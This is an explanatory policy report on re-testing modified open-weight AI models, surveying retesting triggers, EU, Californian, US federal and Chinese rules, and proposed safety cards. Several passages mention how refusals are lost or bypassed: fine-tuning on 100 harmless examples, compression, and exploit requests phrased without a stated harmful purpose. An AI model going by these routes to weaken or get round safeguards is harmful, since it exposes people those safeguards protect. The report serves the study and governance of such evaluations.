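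The absence of refusals probably reflects how the requests were phrased. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of its 30 malicious cyber requests, but those requests stated a harmful purpose. When CAISI gave the model exploit-development tasks without a stated harmful purpose, GLM-5.2 did not refuse either. A user who looked only at CAISI's first test would overestimate the model's safeguards.

SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argues that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". On this view, a weaker model that helps anyone can be more dangerous than a stronger one that refuses harmful requests, and measuring the capability gap between them in months doesn't capture that difference. The argument is convincing when people use a model unmodified, but less so when a skilled attacker can remove an open model's refusals.

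Papadatos also disagrees with Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, about how much defenders gain from open models. Delangue points to Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after a break-in at the company and says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. If so, the same lag of four to seven months may give a software company enough time to prepare but leave a hospital exposed.

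## Who has to test again, and when

Most people who modify an open-weight model have no legal duty to test it again. Developers of the largest models do, but they largely decide for themselves which changes are big enough to require new tests. A *re-evaluation trigger* is an event or condition that requires someone to repeat a safety evaluation. Besides the trigger, a workable rule has to specify who does the testing and which tests they repeat, because most changes don't justify repeating them all.

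### Five kinds of trigger

The main triggers for testing again are a new release, a set amount of added training, a measured jump in capability, a fixed interval, and a new attack or incident. They lead to very different results in three common cases: a developer makes a minor revision to its own model, a company fine-tunes a model on a few thousand customer conversations, or someone gives an old model new tools without changing its weights.

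The need to retest after adding new tools is easy to overlook because the model's files stay the same. Hanna Foerster, a computer science researcher at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the *harness*, the software that turns a chatbot into an agent. An agent that can access a computer's files or run code can do much more than answer dangerous questions.

The entries in this table are inferences from how each trigger works.

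| Trigger | Minor revision | Company's fine-tune | Old model with new tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| New release | Covered, if new weights count even without a new name | Covered only if private use counts as a release | Missed |
| Set amount of added training | Depends on the amount | Missed, unless the amount is tiny | Missed |
| Measured capability jump | Covered if capability rises | Usually missed | Covered, if someone tests the model with the tools |
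| Fixed interval | Covered late | Covered late | Covered late |
| New attack or incident | Covered if somebody reports a problem | Covered if somebody reports a problem | Covered if somebody reports a problem |

The amount of training is a poor guide to how much safety a model loses. Guo and colleagues broke Llama-3.1-8B's refusals with 100 harmless examples, while other models kept theirs after far more training on maths problems. A retesting threshold low enough to include the 100 examples would include almost every fine-tune.

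A capability trigger can miss fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals without making it more capable. The trigger is also circular, since someone has to test the model to learn whether it needs testing. A short screening test mostly solves the circularity, provided that it covers refusals as well as capability.

If models are retested at fixed intervals and changes come at random times, a change goes undetected for half the interval on average, or about three months under a six-month rule. GLM-5.3 launched 59 days after the weights of GLM-5.2 came out, which is less than that average delay. Fixed intervals are more useful for models whose weights nobody is changing, because attacks and tools still improve.

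Incidents can prompt a test quickly, but only after someone notices and reports the harm. Noticing and reporting are less likely when the model runs on a private machine.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* suggests another possible trigger for retesting when a system gets new tools. It rates autonomy on a five-level scale, from systems that only respond to prompts to systems that can acquire resources or modify their own deployment. The paper uses the scale to decide who should have access to a system, but a move up the scale would also be a sensible reason to test again, even if the weights haven't changed.

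No single trigger covers all three cases promptly. A reasonable combination would be a short regression test for any new weights or tools, a fuller evaluation if that test shows a change, and periodic tests of old models that many people still use.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places some of the most detailed duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, usually its developer. They also cover foreign companies that offer models in the EU. The strictest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes this risk if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can designate other models. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to run evaluations that include adversarial tests, assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

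By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, the threshold for a model trained on 32 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek's V4 series was at a minimum, works out at

10²⁵ / (6 × 32 × 10¹²) ≈ 52 billion parameters per token.

Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so a model with more than a trillion parameters in total could stay below the threshold.

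The open-source exemption removes paperwork for smaller models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that, to qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. Article 53 then no longer requires the provider to supply technical documentation to companies that build on the model, or to keep an up-to-date technical file that includes evaluation results. The provider loses the exemption if the model has systemic risk, so a very large open-weight model has the same testing duties as a closed one. But the provider of an exempt model has no duty under these articles to evaluate it.

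The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat everything a provider does to a model after its main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a provider updates a systemic-risk model without repeating the pretraining, the updated version remains subject to the Act but doesn't count as a new model, so the provider doesn't have to start over. How much it has to test again depends on how the update affects the risk.

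The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, is more specific. A signatory writes a model report explaining why the systemic risks of its model are acceptable. It has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code's examples include:

- further post-training, new tools or more computation at the time of use;
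- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- developments that cast doubt on the earlier tests, including better evaluation methods.

If the developer deliberately changes a model already on the market, it must finish updating the report before making the change available. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. The Code combines most of the triggers in the table and covers both revisions and new tools.

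Under these rules, the developer still judges whether a change is material. A developer of open-weight models may not know what tools its users have added. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and no Chinese developer was on the list of signatories the Commission published that August. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the Act, but they can show their compliance in another way.

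### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become a provider itself. According to the Commission's guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out that figure and the original has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations. A modifier's duties cover only its own changes, but if the original has systemic risk and the change exceeds the threshold, the modified model counts as having systemic risk too.

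Almost no fine-tuning comes close to the limit. Updating all the weights takes about as much computation per token as pretraining, so a modifier would reach the limit only by training on about a third of the original number of tokens. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so the limit is about 5 trillion. At 500 tokens each, the 100 examples that broke the model's refusals would contain about 50,000 tokens, a hundred million times fewer than the limit.

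Compression doesn't necessarily involve training, so a host that rounds a model's weights would usually score zero on this measure. But Kadadekar found that some compressed copies refused far fewer harmful requests than the originals.

The threshold makes more sense as a test of who has built a substantially new model. It spares thousands of small companies from duties designed for large developers. But it is unlikely to identify the modifications that damage safety, because the damage depends very little on how much computation they use.

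### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. That total includes calculations used in the developer's later fine-tuning.

The Act requires developers to publish a transparency report no later than the day they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators. The Act does not define "substantially modified", but each large developer must explain in a published framework how it decides when a modification requires a new report.

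This lets outsiders see what triggers new testing, though the developer sets the threshold. The Act also requires developers to disclose their assessments but doesn't require a particular set of tests, so a developer that runs few tests on a revision may have little to disclose. The developer must still follow its own published framework, and California's attorney general can seek penalties if it doesn't.

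Chae and colleagues write that most open-weight models currently fall outside SB 53, because the only models known or projected to exceed its threshold of 10²⁶ calculations are a few closed ones. Someone who fine-tunes a model above that threshold becomes a frontier developer only if they use that much computation themselves.

### The federal testing framework

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and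 the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. The order doesn't address whether a revised version of a covered model needs a new review.

Officials showed the resulting framework to companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed-source models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release, which would make the results more likely to apply to the model the public receives.

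The exclusion soon looked less certain. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials at the same meetings had said that adding open-weight models was under consideration. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the administration was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capability.

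Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the administration has made that change. Axios reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the text was still unpublished. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the August preview. A small American developer may therefore not know whether it should offer its next model for review.

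The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". If so, leaving out open models has a larger effect than the order suggests, because closed developers cannot easily refuse the review.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, notes that the exclusion would cover both Chinese models that many American companies use and American models from Meta and the start-up Reflection AI. Including open models would probably affect the American developers most. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The framework relies on developers' cooperation, and Chinese companies have little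 reason to give an American security agency early access to their models.

The government can still test foreign open-weight models without permission once the weights are public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. These tests give defenders information but come too late to affect the release.

Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that open-weight models need different rules from closed ones because users can modify them and developers cannot recall them. Hedlin opposes a ban because it would leave the world's users with Chinese models, and wants the US government to commit tens of billions of dollars to buying safe and capable open models. Hedlin also thinks the US and China could agree on shared standards more easily if both had frontier open-weight models subject to them. Such an agreement would be the most direct way to address foreign releases,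 but the two countries would have to agree on which changes to a model require a new test.

### China's rules for services

In China, the duty to test depends mainly on whether a company offers a service to the public. The government's 2023 Interim Measures apply to generative AI services for people in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. A developer that only publishes weights does not clearly fall under these measures.

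*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, an official technical document from 2024, states that a service provider should repeat the security assessment after an important update or upgrade to its model. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

Most of the risks in this assessment concern prohibited content, discrimination, privacy and commercial violations, not cyberattacks or loss of control. The developer tests the service, which may have filters that the downloadable weights lack. A Chinese model can therefore pass again after each major update even if no one has tested the weights alone for dangerous abilities. DeepSeek's voluntary policy of December 2026 does require testing the weights without those filters.

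### Safety cards for a single checkpoint

Chae and colleagues propose a *safety card* for open-weight models, a standard form that describes one release and one checkpoint. Anyone who fine-tunes the model, redistributes it, merges it with another, or trains a new model on its output must update or replace the card with new evaluations, because the old results do not automatically apply.

Chae and colleagues first examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, but only 75.2% had safety-specific fields. That figure probably overstates how many provided useful safety information, because the keyword search counted general words such as "capabilities", "availability" and "environment". What a card covered depended mostly on who had made the model, and popular models did not have noticeably fuller documentation than less popular ones.

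The proposed card has fields for:

- the base model and its exact version, and any merging or changes to the architecture;
- other models that influenced the training, for example by generating the data;
- the methods of safety training and whether people or AI systems gave the feedback;
- the model's responses to direct, disguised and repeated harmful requests, with the size and date of the test;
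- whether the developer ran a regression test for lost safety;
- known failures, and what nobody has tested.

A model can inherit refusal behavior, or gaps in it, from another model whose weights it never contained. Users can't see this from the files, so information about other models' influence is useful. Chae and colleagues recommend that modifiers at least spot-check the main safety scenarios after any fine-tuning, even if the change seems minor. Modifiers should also mark which parts of the old model card still apply.

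This would help the company in the fine-tuning example. Its staff would know that the original refusal results no longer applied and could compare their own results with the original ones. The card would help less with new tools. It records which tools the model can use, but it has to be replaced when someone changes or redistributes the model, not when a user later connects a new tool.

The card is also an incomplete record of testing. Numerical benchmarks are optional, so a developer could complete most of the card without giving a result that a modifier can repeat. The card identifies the model by name, version and checkpoint but has no field for a hash, which would tie the results to the exact files. Chae and colleagues suggest cryptographically signed cards and software that passes information on to derivative models, but only as future work.

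Developers might also present their models too favourably. Chae and colleagues concede this and propose outside audits and checks by the websites that host the models. They also cite evidence that mandatory consumer disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform anyone, but they argue that model cards address technically skilled readers. This argument is reasonable for a company building a product, but less so for the many people who download a popular compressed copy and never read its page.

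### Responsibility from developer to deployer

The developer knows the most about the original weights and can test them before release, but it can't test derivatives that don't yet exist. It could use its licence to require anyone who modifies the model to test it again, but 61.4% of the models in the survey by Chae and colleagues have permissive open-source licences, which generally grant broad rights without restricting use. American courts are also often reluctant to enforce terms that a user could reach only through a link, and a developer has few ways to detect violations.

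A model hub such as Hugging Face can see every public derivative that people upload to it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider is the person who develops and uploads the model, not the hub. Chae and colleagues suggest that hubs could still require users to acknowledge the safety information before downloading, give well-documented models a badge or more prominence, and remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. A hub could also label a safety card as out of date when the weights beside it change, without having to judge the model's safety.

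Whoever modifies a model is the first person who can test the new weights, and often the only one who knows how they changed. But modifiers are the hardest people to regulate, because they range from large companies to pseudonymous hobbyists and nearly all fall below the EU's compute threshold.

A host that serves a model to customers chooses the model's numerical precision and may add filters. The host is easy to identify, has the weights, and can run a regression test whenever it changes the precision or the filters.

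Only deployers, the businesses that use a model in a product, know the final combination of weights, tools and permissions, so they are in the best position to test an old model with new tools. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification to a *high-risk system*, such as some used in hiring or education, will require a new conformity assessment, and a business that makes the modification can take on the provider's duties. This part of the Act does not yet apply. For most other uses, the Act does not require a deployer to repeat the model's safety tests.

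*MAIAM* argues that responsibility weakens each time somebody modifies a model and uploads it again. The model in use also differs more from the tested one with each new version. The paper contrasts this with fine-tuning through a company's own service, where the company can detect a harmful change and withdraw access. It proposes keeping the most capable weights private, which would also deny honest users the benefits of modifying them.

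### The case for and against compulsory re-testing

Supporters of compulsory re-testing can cite the well-documented finding that ordinary fine-tuning and compression often weaken a model's refusals. The person making the change may not notice, but a basic test would reveal many of these losses before customers encounter them. It would also correct the misleading impression created when a derivative displays its parent's safety results. Few modifiers have a commercial reason to look for weakened refusals, so voluntary testing will probably remain patchy.

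A company can easily afford a basic test, but not everyone can. Li and colleagues' estimate for their benchmark of agents works out at about $70 to $120 per model. Hugging Face reported in August that about 200 new Qwen derivatives were appearing each day. Testing all of them would cost $14,000 to $24,000 a day, or roughly $5 million to $9 million a year, and much of that would be spent on copies that almost nobody uses. A hobbyist who publishes several experimental merges a week might stop sharing them rather than pay to test each one, and other researchers would lose access to that work.

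Requiring a test only when a model's downloads pass a threshold could reduce the burden. On Hugging Face as a whole, 1.5% of repositories receive 99.2% of downloads. If the same were true of new Qwen derivatives, about three a day would need a test, at a total cost below $400. But a test would come only after many people had downloaded the model, and a dangerous copy with a few dozen users would never reach the threshold. More thorough tests, such as expert evaluation of biological risks, would cost far more.

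Retesting rules are harder to enforce against people who modify models anonymously. A hub can remove an untested model, but its author can upload it again under another name or on another site. A strict rule might also lead people to stop naming the parent model, which would make the hub's records less useful for finding derivatives. Companies that already test their models would bear most of the burden.

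Foreign releases similarly limit what any national rule can achieve. Hall reports that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restrictions on American developers would stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models. The EU's rules formally cover foreign providers, and a company with customers in Europe has a reason to comply, but a group that only publishes weights has much less to lose by ignoring them. The guidelines partly address this. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its release, a company that then builds the model into a product for the EU market counts as the model's provider.

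These objections apply most strongly to a duty on everyone who changes a model, and much less to a duty on hosts and businesses that offer a modified model to customers. These companies can be identified, earn money from the model and know how they have configured it. A local business can also test a model from a foreign or anonymous author before using it, whether or not the author tested it. Small companies would still need an exemption or a cheap standard test.

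Compulsory re-testing is better suited to accidental loss of safeguards. It would do little about deliberate removal, because someone who removes a model's refusals on purpose already knows what a safety test would find. A worst-case test before release addresses that case.
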